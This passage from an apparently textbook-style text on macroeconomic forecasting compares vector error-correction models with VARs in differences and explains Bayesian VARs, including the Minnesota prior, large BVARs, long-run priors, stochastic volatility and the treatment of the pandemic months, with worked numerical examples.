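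How far ahead the advantage lasts depends on how fast the series adjust. The table shows the RMSE of a VECM forecast divided by that of a no-change forecast for the first series in the previous section's example, with independent shocks of variance 1 and known coefficients. In the second row, both adjustment speeds are one-fifth as large.

| Share of the gap that closes each period | 1 period ahead | 4 periods | 20 periods | 100 periods |
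|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 6% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

The VECM's advantage over the no-change forecast peaks a few periods ahead when adjustment is fast. When adjustment is slow, the advantage is almost zero one period ahead and peaks at around 20 periods, or five years of quarterly data. Many forecasters would call that a long horizon, so Engle and Yoo's advice can still hold in practice even though the advantage eventually disappears. The VECM would have a smaller advantage over a VAR in differences with several lags, which would do somewhat better than the no-change forecast because past changes contain some information about the gap.

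### Scoring the gap as well as the levels

Suppose one forecaster predicts both consumption and income 5 per cent too high, and another predicts consumption 5 per cent too high and income 5 per cent too low. Their summed squared errors are the same, but the first correctly predicts the share of income that households spend, while the second overstates it by about 10 per cent.

Christoffersen and Diebold propose a measure that distinguishes the two. For $n$ series with $r$ long-run relations, it adds up the squared errors for the $r$ gaps and for the changes in the other $n-r$ series. In their example the VECM scores 2 and the separate models 2.62 at every horizon, so the VECM keeps its advantage even at long horizons. The difference comes entirely from the gap, where the error variance is 1 for the VECM and 1.62 for the separate models. The separate models' error for the gap is bounded too,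 because the actual series stay together whichever model is used.

The measure can be used only when the weights in the long-run relation are known, as economic theory implies they are in some cases, such as consumption and income. It suits a finance ministry that needs a forecast of the saving rate, or an energy agency that publishes energy use per unit of output. Ordinary mean squared error is better for someone who only wants the level of output in ten years, and imposing cointegration will probably improve that forecast little.

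### When the normal gap shifts

These results assume that the long-run relation stays the same. If it shifts, the model corrects towards the wrong equilibrium, which is why Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, prefer the name "equilibrium correction" to "error correction".

Suppose a series $y$ moves 20 per cent of the way towards its normal gap from $x$ each period, while $x$ stays at 100. The normal gap has been zero, so $y$ is also at 100. A reform then permanently raises the normal gap to 10, and $y$ starts to climb towards 110. The table shows one-period-ahead forecasts, without random shocks, from a VECM that still uses the old normal gap and from the simplest model in differences, which predicts no change.

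| Periods since the reform | Latest $y$ | Next $y$ | VECM forecast | VECM error | No-change error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.00 | 102.00 | 100.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 102.00 | 103.60 | 101.60 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 106.72 | 107.38 | 105.38 | 2.00 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 108.93 | 109.14 | 107.14 | 2.00 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 109.88 | 109.91 | 107.91 | 2.00 | 0.02 |

Neither model can predict the reform, so both start with the same error. After that, each no-change forecast uses the latest value of $y$, which already reflects part of the shift. The VECM uses the same value but predicts a fall back towards 100, so its one-period-ahead error stays at 2, the adjustment speed times the shift. Errors are larger at longer horizons. Ten periods after the reform, the VECM's forecast for four periods ahead is 5.9 too low, against 0.6 for the no-change forecast.

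A change in the adjustment speed harms the VECM's forecast much less. If $y$ is 10 above its normal level and the speed rises from 20 to 30 per cent, the VECM predicts a fall of 2 when the true fall is 3. Its error is 1, compared with 3 for the no-change forecast.

Clements and Hendry tested this on British wages, prices and unemployment, building on earlier work by Grayham Mizon. They estimated a VECM on data from 1966 to 1979 and forecast 1980 to 1993, a period that began with a deep recession and a change of economic policy. Quarterly wage growth averaged 2.1 per cent over the forecast period. The VECM overpredicted it by about 0.8 percentage points on average, and a VAR in differences by about 0.4 points. Removing the gap from the VECM's equations also reduced its average error to 0.4 points, as did using a long-run relation estimated on data through 1993, which a forecaster in 1980 could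 not have had. The original relation had fitted the earlier data well, and the usual significance tests supported it.

### Intercept correction

Intercept correction adds a VECM's recent error to its forecasts, so forecasters can correct them without re-estimating the model. In the example above, the latest error is 2. Adding 2 to the predicted change in every future period makes all later forecasts exact, because it has the same effect as raising the normal gap to 10.

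In real data, the latest error also contains a random shock. If that shock is 1, the correction becomes 3, which implies a normal gap of 15. Clements and Hendry show that applying the latest error at every step removes the bias after a one-off shift in the constants, but more than doubles the variance of the forecast errors. Averaging several recent errors makes the correction less noisy, as long as the shift happened long enough ago to affect them all. A forecaster can also correct only the first step or let the correction taper off, which adds less noise but leaves some of the bias.

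The British forecasts show the trade-off. The figures below are for the level of wages, in per cent. Each RMSE is calculated from the mean and standard deviation that Clements and Hendry report for the errors.

| Model | Average overprediction, 4 quarters | RMSE, 4 quarters | Average overprediction, 12 quarters | RMSE, 12 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR in differences | 1.9 | 3.2 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
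| VECM | 3.6 | 5.2 | 8.9 | 9.6 |
| VECM plus latest error | 0.9 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 12.6 |
| VECM plus average of last four errors | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 9.0 |

Twelve quarters ahead, correcting by the latest error removed almost two thirds of the bias but more than tripled the standard deviation of the errors, so the forecasts got worse overall. Correcting by the four-quarter average did better. When Clements and Hendry also corrected the unemployment equation, tapering the correction off, the VECM had a lower combined squared error than the VAR in differences for up to ten quarters ahead, and about 20 per cent lower at short horizons.

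A partial correction can also help forecasts that do not come from a VECM. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) adds a fraction of the previous error to an average of several forecasts. In the most recent period it covers, the best fraction reduced RMSE by up to 31 per cent one quarter ahead and 13 per cent four quarters ahead. The gains were small over the full period excluding the pandemic. The best fraction is known only in hindsight, and fractions estimated from past data generally did worse.

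### Contests between VECMs and VARs

Most of the direct comparisons on macroeconomic data are old. An unusually broad one comes from Norway's central bank. In *Error-correction versus differencing in macroeconometric forecasting*, Eitrheim, Husebø and Nymoen (1998) used the bank's forecasting model, RIMINI, which had 205 equations. Of these, 26 described economic behaviour and contained error-correction terms. They built two rival models in differences, one by deleting those terms and re-estimating the equations, the other by re-specifying each equation until its errors looked random. They also included fourth-order autoregressions and a rule holding each variable's annual growth rate at its latest value. They estimated the models on data through 1991 and forecast 43 variables for 1992–1994. The table counts how often each model had the lowest RMSE, with a tie counted for every model that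 shared it.

| Forecast period | Error correction | Differences, re-specified | Differences, terms deleted | Autoregressions | Constant annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–1994 (12 quarters) | 24 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 1992 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| 1993 | 17 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 11 |
| 1994 | 13 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 16 |

Over three years, the error-correction model was clearly the most accurate, and deleting its long-run terms without re-specifying the equations clearly gave the worst forecasts. Over one year, the growth rule was most often the most accurate in two of the three comparisons.

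Bank lending rates show why the starting date matters. They fell from an average of 13.4 per cent in 1992 to 10.6 per cent in 1993. In forecasts that began in 1993, the re-specified model in differences started from the latest fall and was nearly exact for most of the next two years, while the error-correction model overpredicted rates throughout. A year later the error-correction model was forecasting well again, which suggests that the shift was temporary.

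The Norwegian result covers a single economic upswing, and many of the 43 variables move together, so it provides far fewer than 43 independent tests. All the multi-equation models also used the actual values of foreign demand, government spending and other outside variables, which a forecaster in 1992 would have had to predict. This gave them an advantage over the autoregressions and the growth rule, but not over one another.

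Hoffman and Rasche (1996), in *Assessing forecast performance in a cointegrated system*, compared a US money-demand system in levels, in differences and as a VECM. The system had three long-run relations, one for money demand, one between interest rates and inflation, and one between two interest rates. They found that the VECM improved some forecasts, generally at longer horizons, and that the gain depended on how they transformed the data before scoring. Christoffersen and Diebold cite the same study as evidence that cointegration does little for long-horizon accuracy. The two readings differ less than they seem to, because the gains were selective and a deviation from a long-run relation that closes slowly can still matter several years ahead. In Allen and Fildes's count, mostly of one-step-ahead forecasts, the VAR in differences beat the VECM for five of the six series.

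Anderson, Hoffman and Rasche (2002), in *A vector error-correction forecasting model of the US economy*, used four long-run relations from economic theory in a model of six series: consumer prices, the GDP price index, real money balances, real GDP, and short and long interest rates. For the 1990s, its forecasts of individual series were about as accurate as those of government agencies and private forecasters, and its forecasts of all the series together were somewhat more accurate than those of a random walk. These results make the VECM a credible forecasting tool, but they provide little evidence about the value of cointegration itself, because none of these comparisons was with the same model without its long-run relations.

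In *Beating the VAR* (2015), Lyhagen, Ekberg and Eidestedt found that a VECM consistently forecast Swedish GDP better than an unrestricted VAR. Intercept correction improved the VECM further but did not help the VAR. At some horizons, the corrected VECM was significantly more accurate than the VAR.

Researchers have found that error-correction models do not forecast exchange rates better than models in differences, and they usually attribute this to errors in estimating the adjustment. Moosa and Vaz (2016), in *Cointegration, error correction and exchange rate forecasting*, argue that the two kinds of model have similar dynamics, so neither should be expected to forecast better in general. They add that restrictions from economic theory need not help, because the theory may be wrong.

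Allen and Fildes collected the comparisons published up to 2001. Among 85 series with at least one long-run relation, error correction beat a VAR in differences for 55 and lost for 29. The RIMINI study supplied 31 of those wins and 12 of the losses, and without it error correction has 24 wins and 17 losses. Against an unrestricted VAR in levels, models that used unit-root and cointegration tests won 21 times and lost 21 times, with one tie. One study of US wheat prices supplied 12 of those losses, and without it the models have 21 wins and 9 losses. The evidence therefore modestly favours error correction, but the number of independent tests is small. Where the original studies found or assumed no cointegration, a VAR in differences did better for eight series out of ten.

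Apart from the Swedish study, these macroeconomic comparisons predate the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, either of which could have shifted long-run relations. In a more recent test from finance, *Rethinking Portfolio Risk* (2025) used VECMs to forecast the volatility of US shares from its long-run relation with market volatility. At horizons of 5 to 30 minutes and 5 to 30 days, the VECMs were more accurate than a standard method based on covariances, though their advantage narrowed at the longest horizons. Christoffersen and Diebold predict this pattern, but the rival method was not a VAR, and financial volatility behaves very differently from output or emissions.

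### The wrong transformation

A VECM also depends on whether the forecaster takes logarithms. Chao, Corradi and Swanson (2000), in *Data Transformation and Forecasting in Models With Unit Roots and Cointegration*, simulated pairs of series that were cointegrated in logs. They fitted each model once to the logs and once to the raw values, choosing the lags and the rank from the data, and forecast one period ahead. These are mean squared errors for the log of one series, from samples of 100 observations with a slight upward drift:

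| Model | Fitted to logs (correct) | Fitted to raw values (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| VECM | 0.101 | 0.210 |
| VAR in differences | 0.103 | 0.194 |
| VAR in levels | 0.100 | 0.282 |

With the correct transformation, the choice of model hardly mattered. The wrong transformation roughly doubled the errors of the VECM and the VAR in differences and reversed their ranking, while the VAR in levels fell from first to last.

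Faulty cointegration tests are a likely reason. Chao and colleagues generated series that were unrelated in logs and applied Johansen's trace test to the raw values. The test found a false relation in 34 per cent of samples with 100 observations and 94 per cent of those with 500. This mistake is more common in longer samples because the curvature of an exponential trend becomes more pronounced.

The opposite mistake, taking logs of series that were cointegrated in raw values, usually raised the errors by less than 1 per cent. Those simulated series started at 100 and had shocks of about 1, so their logs were nearly linear in the raw values. The choice between logs and raw values is likely to matter more for series that grow several-fold over the sample, as output and energy use do in many countries.

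### When the restriction pays

If a cointegrating relation exists but has shifted, the formulas in Eitrheim and colleagues imply that the VECM's systematic error is proportional to the shift in the normal gap. The systematic error of a model in differences is proportional to the distance between the current gap and the new normal gap. If the adjustment speed is unchanged, the VECM is therefore more accurate on average as long as the shift is smaller than the gap's usual standard deviation. Suppose the share of income that households spend normally varies around 90 per cent with a standard deviation of 2 points. After a permanent move to 91, the VECM would still be more accurate on average, but after a move to 95, a model in differences or an intercept correction would be better.

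A VECM can improve most on a model in differences when the gap is unusually large, because the two models give almost the same forecast when the gap is near its normal level. But an unusually large gap may also be the first sign that the relation has shifted. Recent forecast errors help to distinguish a shift from a temporary deviation. If the VECM has predicted a correction for several quarters in a row and the gap has not narrowed, a shift is more likely. One missed correction is weak evidence of a shift, particularly if only a few per cent of the gap normally closes each quarter.

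The forecaster also needs enough data to estimate the adjustment speeds, and a reason to believe in the cointegrating relation beyond a single rank test. A Bayesian prior can help when that reason is weak. An early Bayesian VECM in *A Bayesian Vector Error Corrections Model of the U.S. Economy* (1998) forecast output, inflation and unemployment with a lower RMSE than the paper's alternative specifications.

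## How Bayesian vector autoregressions limit overfitting

A Bayesian vector autoregression (BVAR) has the same equations as an ordinary VAR, but the forecaster estimates the coefficients using a prior, a probability distribution that describes which values are plausible before anyone looks at the data. When the data contain little information about a coefficient, its estimate stays near the prior mean, an effect called shrinkage.

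Robert Litterman helped develop the method at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. In *Forecasting With Bayesian Vector Autoregressions*, Litterman (1986) reported that five years of forecasts from a small BVAR, without manual adjustment, were about as accurate as those of the best-known commercial forecasters. He argued that economic data are scarcer than they look, because most of the short-run movement in output or prices comes from the business cycle and the record contains only a few cycles. Modelers usually respond by including a handful of variables and leaving out the rest, which treats the included coefficients as completely unknown and the others as exactly zero, whereas a prior can express any degree of certainty between these extremes.

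### The Minnesota prior

Litterman's prior, now known as the Minnesota prior, starts from the guess that each series is a random walk, possibly with drift. In each equation, the prior mean is one for the coefficient on the variable's own first lag and zero for every other lag coefficient. For a variable that clearly returns to its mean, such as a growth rate, forecasters usually set the prior mean for the first own lag to zero too.

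The prior also specifies how far each coefficient is likely to be from its centre. Let $a_{ij,\ell}$ be the coefficient on lag $\ell$ of variable $j$ in the equation for variable $i$. Taking square roots of the variances in Bańbura, Giannone and Reichlin (2010), in *Large Bayesian Vector Auto Regressions*, gives these standard deviations:

$$\mathrm{sd}(a_{ii,\ell}) = \frac{\tau}{\ell}, \qquad \mathrm{sd}(a_{ij,\ell}) = w\,\frac{\tau}{\ell}\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_j} \quad (j \neq i)$$

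The overall tightness is $\tau$, and a smaller value means more shrinkage. The weight $w$, between zero and one, tightens the prior on other variables' lags, and dividing by $\ell$ tightens it at longer lags. The ratio $\sigma_i/\sigma_j$ adjusts for units, and forecasters usually take it from the residuals of a separate autoregression for each variable. With $\tau = 0.2$, $w = 0.5$ and variables on the same scale, the standard deviations are:

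| Lag | Own lags | Lags of another variable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 12 | 0.017 | 0.008 |

For a single coefficient, the BVAR estimate is an average of the least-squares estimate $\hat a$ and the prior mean $m$. Each is weighted by its precision, which is one over its squared standard error $s$ or squared prior standard deviation $v$:

$$\frac{\hat a/s^2 + m/v^2}{1/s^2 + 1/v^2}$$

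Suppose least squares gives 0.6 for a variable's own first lag, with a standard error of 0.3, and the prior has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The precisions are 11.1 and 25, so the prior gets 69 per cent of the weight and the BVAR estimate is 0.88. If the standard error were 0.1, the precision of the data would be 100, so the prior would get 20 per cent of the weight and the estimate would be 0.68.

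For a stationary series, reducing a standard error from 0.3 to 0.1 takes roughly nine times as many observations, or 270 years of annual data instead of 30. The prior therefore has the most influence in short samples, where a badly chosen one also does the most harm.

Coefficients on other variables shrink much more. Given the standard deviations in the table, an estimate of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.3 shrinks to 0.03 at the first lag and 0.002 at the fourth. A forecaster can therefore include a year or more of lags without choosing a cut-off.

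The formula applies to a single coefficient. Because the regressors in a VAR are correlated, the software applies a matrix version to all the coefficients together. Forecasters often do this by adding artificial observations to the data and running least squares. In the example above, with an error variance of 1, one extra observation with both the variable and its lag equal to 5 has exactly the same effect as the prior, because it adds 25, the prior's precision, to the sum of squares and to the sum of cross-products.

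### How much the prior helps in short samples

Litterman simulated a variable that depended on six others, with coefficients that were likely to be smaller for each successive variable. He estimated the coefficients in 3,000 samples, using least squares with one to six variables, a stepwise method that chose variables by significance tests, and a Bayesian method with all six. The table shows the mean squared error of the coefficient estimates. In the last column, the prior variance is four times too large.

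| Variance explained | Observations | Least squares, best number of variables | Least squares, all six | Stepwise | Bayesian | Bayesian, prior too loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 13 | 0.902 | 4.227 | 1.873 | 0.615 | 0.809 |
| 27% | 31 | 0.555 | 1.023 | 0.693 | 0.379 | 0.518 |
| 97% | 13 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.055 | 0.034 | 0.047 |
| 97% | 31 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.012 |

With noisy data and 13 observations, the prior reduced the error by 85 per cent compared with least squares on all six variables. It also did better than using the best fixed number of variables, which a forecaster would have known only in hindsight. When the data were almost free of noise and there were 31 observations, the prior made no difference.

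Litterman admitted that the test favoured the Bayesian method, because he drew the true coefficients from the same distribution as the prior. The loose prior gives a fairer test, and in the noisy samples it still beat every version of least squares. But it was also centred on the correct value, and a prior centred on the wrong one could do much worse.

In practice, the Minnesota prior's centre seems reasonable for macroeconomic series. In *Forecasting and Conditional Projection Using Realistic Prior Distributions*, Doan, Litterman and Sims found that a ten-variable BVAR forecast better out of sample than separate equations for each variable. The prior weakened the variables' effects on one another, but considerable interaction remained.

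### Choosing the tightness

A very small $\tau$ turns the BVAR into a set of random walks, and a very large one turns it back into least squares. Early users set this tightness parameter by convention or by trying several values. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2015), in *Prior Selection for Vector Autoregressions*, instead treat it as another unknown to estimate from the data.

Their method relies on the marginal likelihood, the probability density that the model gives to the observed data after averaging over all the coefficient values the prior allows. In the one-coefficient example, the least-squares estimate of 0.6 is 0.4 away from the prior mean. Before seeing the data, the forecaster would expect estimates to be distributed around 1 with variance $0.3^2 + \tau^2$. This gives the observed estimate the following densities:

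| Tightness $\tau$ | 0.05 | 0.26 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density at 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.19 |

A loose prior does badly because it spreads probability over many values that did not occur, and a tight prior does badly when the estimates are further from its centre than sampling error can explain. One coefficient is barely enough to distinguish $\tau = 0.05$ from $\tau = 0.26$, but a VAR has hundreds or thousands of coefficients that share the same $\tau$, which together are much more informative.

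The marginal likelihood also equals the product of the densities that the model gives to each observation using only the earlier ones. It therefore rewards good one-step-ahead forecasts within the estimation sample, without requiring the forecaster to hold back any data. With conjugate priors, the forecaster can calculate the marginal likelihood directly from a formula. The forecaster can also put a prior on $\tau$ itself to keep $\tau$ from taking extreme values when the data are uninformative.

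### BVARs with more than a hundred variables

Bańbura and colleagues showed that shrinkage alone can handle a very large VAR, without excluding variables from individual equations, if the prior becomes tighter as the model grows. Until the late 2000s, most economists thought shrinkage alone was not enough. Litterman, for example, had excluded many variables from each equation of a 40-variable model.

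Their largest model had 131 monthly US series and 13 lags, which makes 1,704 coefficients per equation. They estimated it on rolling windows of 120 months. Least squares has no unique solution with so few observations, but adding the prior's artificial observations makes the calculation possible.

Shrinkage this strong can keep most of the useful information because macroeconomic series mostly move together. It would remove most of that information if each series carried a separate signal. Suppose a hundred series each equal the business cycle plus independent noise. A coefficient of 0.01 on each adds up to a full response to the cycle, while averaging reduces the noise variance to a hundredth. Bańbura and colleagues took this argument from earlier work by De Mol and others on single regressions with many correlated predictors.

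For each model size, they set the tightness so that the model fitted employment, consumer prices and the federal funds rate in the 1960s as closely as a three-variable VAR without shrinkage. They then forecast these three variables through 2003. The table gives RMSE ratios against a random walk with drift, calculated from their reported ratios of mean squared errors.

| | 3 variables | 7 variables | 20 variables | 131 variables |
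|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tightness $\tau$ | No shrinkage | 0.262 | 0.108 | 0.035 |
| Employment, 3 months ahead | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Employment, 12 months | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Consumer prices, 3 months | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Consumer prices, 12 months | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Federal funds rate, 3 months | 1.33 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Federal funds rate, 12 months | 1.61 | 1.31 | 1.22 | 1.39 |

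Most of the improvement came with the first 20 variables, and only the employment forecasts gained much from the other 111. The large model's success shows that extra variables need not cause overfitting, which is useful to a forecaster who needs predictions for all of them, but it is weaker evidence that those variables improve forecasts of the main aggregates. Sznajderska and Haug (2023), in *Bayesian VARs of the U.S. economy before and during the pandemic*, also found only small gains from a large BVAR over a small one.

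The three-variable column also exaggerates the gains, because that model had 13 lags and no shrinkage. When Bańbura and colleagues used a standard criterion to choose fewer lags for the same model, its forecasts improved considerably. Three months ahead, the 131-variable BVAR's RMSE was 29 per cent lower than that version's for employment and 10 per cent lower for consumer prices. Twelve months ahead, it was 10 per cent higher for the federal funds rate.

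Shrinkage reduced forecast error far more for the seven-variable model with 13 lags. Its RMSE ratio for the federal funds rate twelve months ahead fell from 6.9 with least squares to 1.3 with the Minnesota prior. The 131-variable BVAR also beat most versions of a factor-augmented VAR, which adds a few common factors to a small VAR.

Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, found that shrinkage in large datasets was essential for forecasting unemployment one month ahead, while nonlinear relations added little.

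The conjugate prior that makes models of this size quick to estimate requires $w = 1$. Apart from the adjustment for units, it therefore shrinks the coefficients on a variable's own lags and on other variables' lags equally, whereas Litterman's original prior shrank those on other variables' lags more.

### Levels without unit-root tests

Many forecasters estimate BVARs in levels without testing for unit roots. The Minnesota prior favours a unit root in each series, but the data can move the estimate away from one. With normally distributed shocks, the formula for combining the estimate and the prior is the same whether or not the series has a unit root. Unit-root tests need special critical values because they depend on how estimates would vary across repeated samples, whereas the Bayesian calculation uses only the observed sample. Estimating in levels also lets the model respond to gaps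 between cointegrated series without the forecaster having to choose the cointegrating rank first.

The forecaster still has to choose whether to centre the prior for the coefficient on each series' own first lag on one or zero. Bańbura and colleagues chose one for the series that earlier researchers had differenced and zero for the rest. A wrong choice does less harm than wrongly differencing a series, because the data can partly correct it, but the correction is weakest in short samples.

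A prior centred on a unit root removes only part of the downward bias in the estimates. In the earlier example of a random walk that stands 10 units above its mean, a model with $\phi = 0.95$ forecasts a value of 5.4 after twelve periods. If the estimate and a prior centred on 1 have equal weight, $\phi$ becomes 0.975 and the forecast rises to 7.4, which is still below the correct forecast of 10.

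A less obvious problem comes from the first observations in the sample. An estimated VAR implies a path that the series would have followed from their starting values without any shocks. Suppose a random walk starts at 0 and drifts up by chance to about 10 over 60 periods. A model with $\phi = 0.95$ and a mean of 10 would predict a rise to 6.4 after 20 periods and 9.5 after 60, even without shocks. In this model, the chance movement appears as a predictable return to the mean, so the long-range forecasts are too confident.

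Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2017), in *Priors for the Long Run*, prove that for a driftless random walk this false predictability persists even in very long samples. The problem is worse in a VAR, where the path without shocks can combine many exponential curves, up to the number of variables times the number of lags. They fitted a seven-variable VAR with five lags to US data from 1955 to 1994. According to the least-squares estimates, someone who knew the coefficients in 1955 could have predicted most of the long rise and fall in interest rates. The Minnesota prior at conventional settings gave almost the same implausible result.

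### Priors on unit roots and long-run relations

Forecasters deal with this problem by adding further priors about $\Pi$, the matrix that multiplies last period's levels in the error-correction form and is zero in a VAR in differences.

The sum-of-coefficients prior, which Doan, Litterman and Sims introduced, pulls $\Pi$ towards zero. It adds one artificial observation for each variable, in which that variable is at a typical level in the current period and at every lag, while the other variables and the constant are zero. The model then tends to forecast that a variable which has been steady will stay where it is. Bańbura and colleagues call this "inexact differencing". In their 131-variable model, adding the prior reduced the RMSE ratio twelve months ahead from 1.39 to 0.96 for the federal funds rate and from 0.88 to 0.71 for employment. In the 20-variable model, the same two ratios fell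 from 1.22 to 0.96 and from 0.93 to 0.77. In the seven-variable model, however, the ratio for the federal funds rate three months ahead rose from 1.03 to 1.13.

A very tight sum-of-coefficients prior gives each series its own random walk, which rules out cointegration. Christopher Sims and Tao Zha designed the dummy-initial-observation prior to remove this bias. It adds one artificial observation in which every variable equals its early average and the constant is included as in the real data. If $\bar y_0$ is the vector of those averages, the prior pulls $c + \Pi \bar y_0$ towards zero. This expression is close to zero when the model has unit roots and little drift, or when its long-run means are close to where the series began. In either case, a return from unusual starting values can't account for much of the later movement. When Giannone and colleagues added this prior to the other two,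 it had almost no further effect.

Their own prior uses economic theory to decide which combinations of series probably have a trend. In many growth models, output and investment share a common trend, while the ratio of investment to output is stationary. The forecaster defines a matrix $H$ whose rows contain these combinations, and rewrites the model so that the changes depend on $H y_{t-1}$ instead of $y_{t-1}$. The prior then pulls the response to each combination towards zero, with a standard deviation proportional to

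$$\frac{\phi_i}{|H_i \bar y_0|}$$

where $H_i$ is row $i$ of $H$ and $\phi_i$ is a tightness setting, usually around one. Trending combinations tend to start from larger values than stationary ones, so the prior shrinks the responses to them more.

For example, suppose log output starts at 5.6 and log investment at 4.1. Their sum, which represents the common trend, is 9.7, and the log ratio of investment to output is −1.5. The table shows the prior standard deviations of the responses, in units of the standard deviation of the shocks, when all the tightness settings equal one.

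| Prior | Response to the common trend | Response to the investment ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of coefficients | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Long-run prior | 0.10 | 0.67 |

The long-run prior allows a much stronger correction when investment is unusually high relative to output, but does not require one. A VECM is the extreme case in which the response to the common trend is exactly zero and the response to the ratio has no prior. The long-run prior could become too tight for a stationary combination with a large mean, so it helps to estimate each $\phi_i$ from the data instead of fixing it at one.

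Giannone and colleagues tested the long-run prior on forecasts of US data from 1985 to early 2013, up to ten years ahead. In a model of output, consumption and investment, the BVAR with this prior was more accurate than one with the Minnesota prior alone. The gains appeared two to three years ahead and were large from five years onwards. The BVAR with the long-run prior was also more accurate than a VECM that imposed the common trend. The sum-of-coefficients prior improved on the Minnesota prior too, but was clearly less accurate than the long-run prior for investment and the ratio of investment to output. Both the sum-of-coefficients prior and the long-run prior allowed for the steady drift in the ratio of consumption to output, but only the long-run prior allowed enough for the investment ratio's tendency to return to its mean.

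These results complicate Christoffersen and Diebold's finding that cointegration does little to improve long-horizon forecasts of individual series. Part of the gain comes from limiting false predictability, which they did not consider. Another part comes from the investment ratio itself, where their argument implies a lasting advantage.

The seven-variable version also included wages, hours worked, inflation and the short-term interest rate. The long-run prior again generally did better than the other priors, especially for inflation, interest rates and consumption. For output, consumption and wages, however, every BVAR in levels did worse than a simple VAR in differences, mostly because of forecasts made in the late 1970s. Inflation was then at a record high, and high inflation had usually preceded weak growth, so the models predicted a deep and lasting fall in output, but the recession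 of the early 1980s ended fairly quickly. When Giannone and colleagues removed the effect of the common trend in inflation and interest rates, the forecasts of output and wages improved, but the inflation forecasts got worse.

This is the strongest evidence against running a BVAR in levels by default. A VAR in differences is a sensible benchmark for any long-range BVAR forecast, especially when a variable is far outside its past range.

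### Stochastic volatility

The models described so far assume that the typical size of shocks is the same in every period, but US shocks were large in the 1970s, 2008 and 2020 and much smaller in between. A model with constant variance therefore gives forecast ranges that are too wide in calm periods and too narrow in turbulent ones.

Stochastic volatility allows the variance to change gradually. In the version that Chopin, Fulop and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian inference, on-line forecasting and model choice for large VAR models*, use, the shock to each equation is

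$$\varepsilon_t = e^{h_t/2}\,u_t, \qquad h_t = h_{t-1} + e_t$$

where $u_t$ has variance 1 and $h_t$, the log of the shock's variance, follows a random walk. A fixed set of coefficients then allows the shocks in different equations to be correlated. The model estimates $h_t$ along with the other unknowns, and automatically gives less weight to observations from volatile periods. If shocks are five times their usual size, an observation counts for one twenty-fifth as much. Chopin and colleagues cite work by Todd Clark from 2011 in which stochastic volatility materially improved real-time density forecasts, which predict a whole probability distribution.

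The main drawback of stochastic volatility is computing time. It rules out the convenient formulas for constant-variance models, so the forecaster has to simulate many draws of the coefficients and volatilities. The computation per draw used to grow with the sixth power of the number of variables. Newer methods have reduced this to the fourth power, but moving from 15 variables to 131 still multiplies the computation by about 5,800. Chopin and colleagues' method produces useful draws faster, although its computation grows at the same rate. On 15 monthly US series with nine lags, it was about 14 times as efficient as the standard method for the VAR coefficients and 3.4 times as efficient for the volatilities.

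They also developed a method that updates the forecasts and the marginal likelihood as each observation arrives, without re-estimating the model from the start. Forecasters can use it to see when one lag length starts to outperform another. They demonstrated it on six variables, far fewer than the largest BVARs include.

Volatility may also affect the expected path of the economy, for instance if firms postpone investment when they are uncertain. Hiraki, Chib and Omori (2026), in *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels*, add this effect to a VAR with a Minnesota prior and let a few common factors drive much of the volatility. They test it on 20 quarterly US series from 1960 to 2024, most of them in growth rates. During the 2008 financial crisis, the model forecast more of the variables better than a standard VAR with stochastic volatility did. During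 the pandemic, a simpler version with static factors beat the benchmark models. The best treatment of volatility therefore seems to depend on the crisis, which makes it hard to choose a model in advance.

### The pandemic months

The US unemployment rate rose by about 10 percentage points in April 2020, many times more than in any earlier post-war month. Least squares gives such observations heavy weight. Suppose an AR(1) with $\phi = 0.5$ has 100 ordinary observations with shocks of variance 1. The series then falls from its mean to −20 in one month and rebounds to 8 in the next. Including the rebound changes the estimate of $\phi$ from 0.50 to about −0.18.

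Shrinkage offers little protection against an extreme value. In this example, the extreme value adds 400 to the sum of squares, while a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 adds only 25. That prior would move the estimate from −0.18 to −0.17.

The simplest remedy is to drop the pandemic months from the estimation, which restores the estimate of 0.50. But the remaining data then contain no example of such shocks, so the model's forecast ranges may be too narrow. A second option is to keep those months and specify a larger shock variance for them. If the forecaster assumes that the shocks' standard deviation was 20 times its usual size, the rebound gets a weight of one four-hundredth and the estimate is 0.49. The forecaster must also decide when the unusual period began and how quickly it faded.

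With stochastic volatility, that decision depends on the data, but the usual form suits gradual changes better than a sudden spike. When log volatility follows a random walk, the model's forecasts treat any increase as lasting, so forecast ranges may stay very wide long after the shock has passed. Hiraki and colleagues instead let log volatility return to its mean. Under their prior, an average of 86% of a volatility shock carries over to the next quarter, so about half of it fades within five quarters.

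None of these remedies corrects the forecasts made during the pandemic. With $\phi$ back at 0.50, the model in the example still predicts −10 for the month after the collapse, when the actual value was 8. The coefficients describe how the economy recovers from ordinary shocks, and businesses that reopen after a lockdown recover much faster. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, cite a comparison from the same year in which the pretrained forecaster Chronos-2 outperformed BVARs most in crisis periods, when relations estimated from earlier data no longer held.

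## How dynamic factor models condense many series

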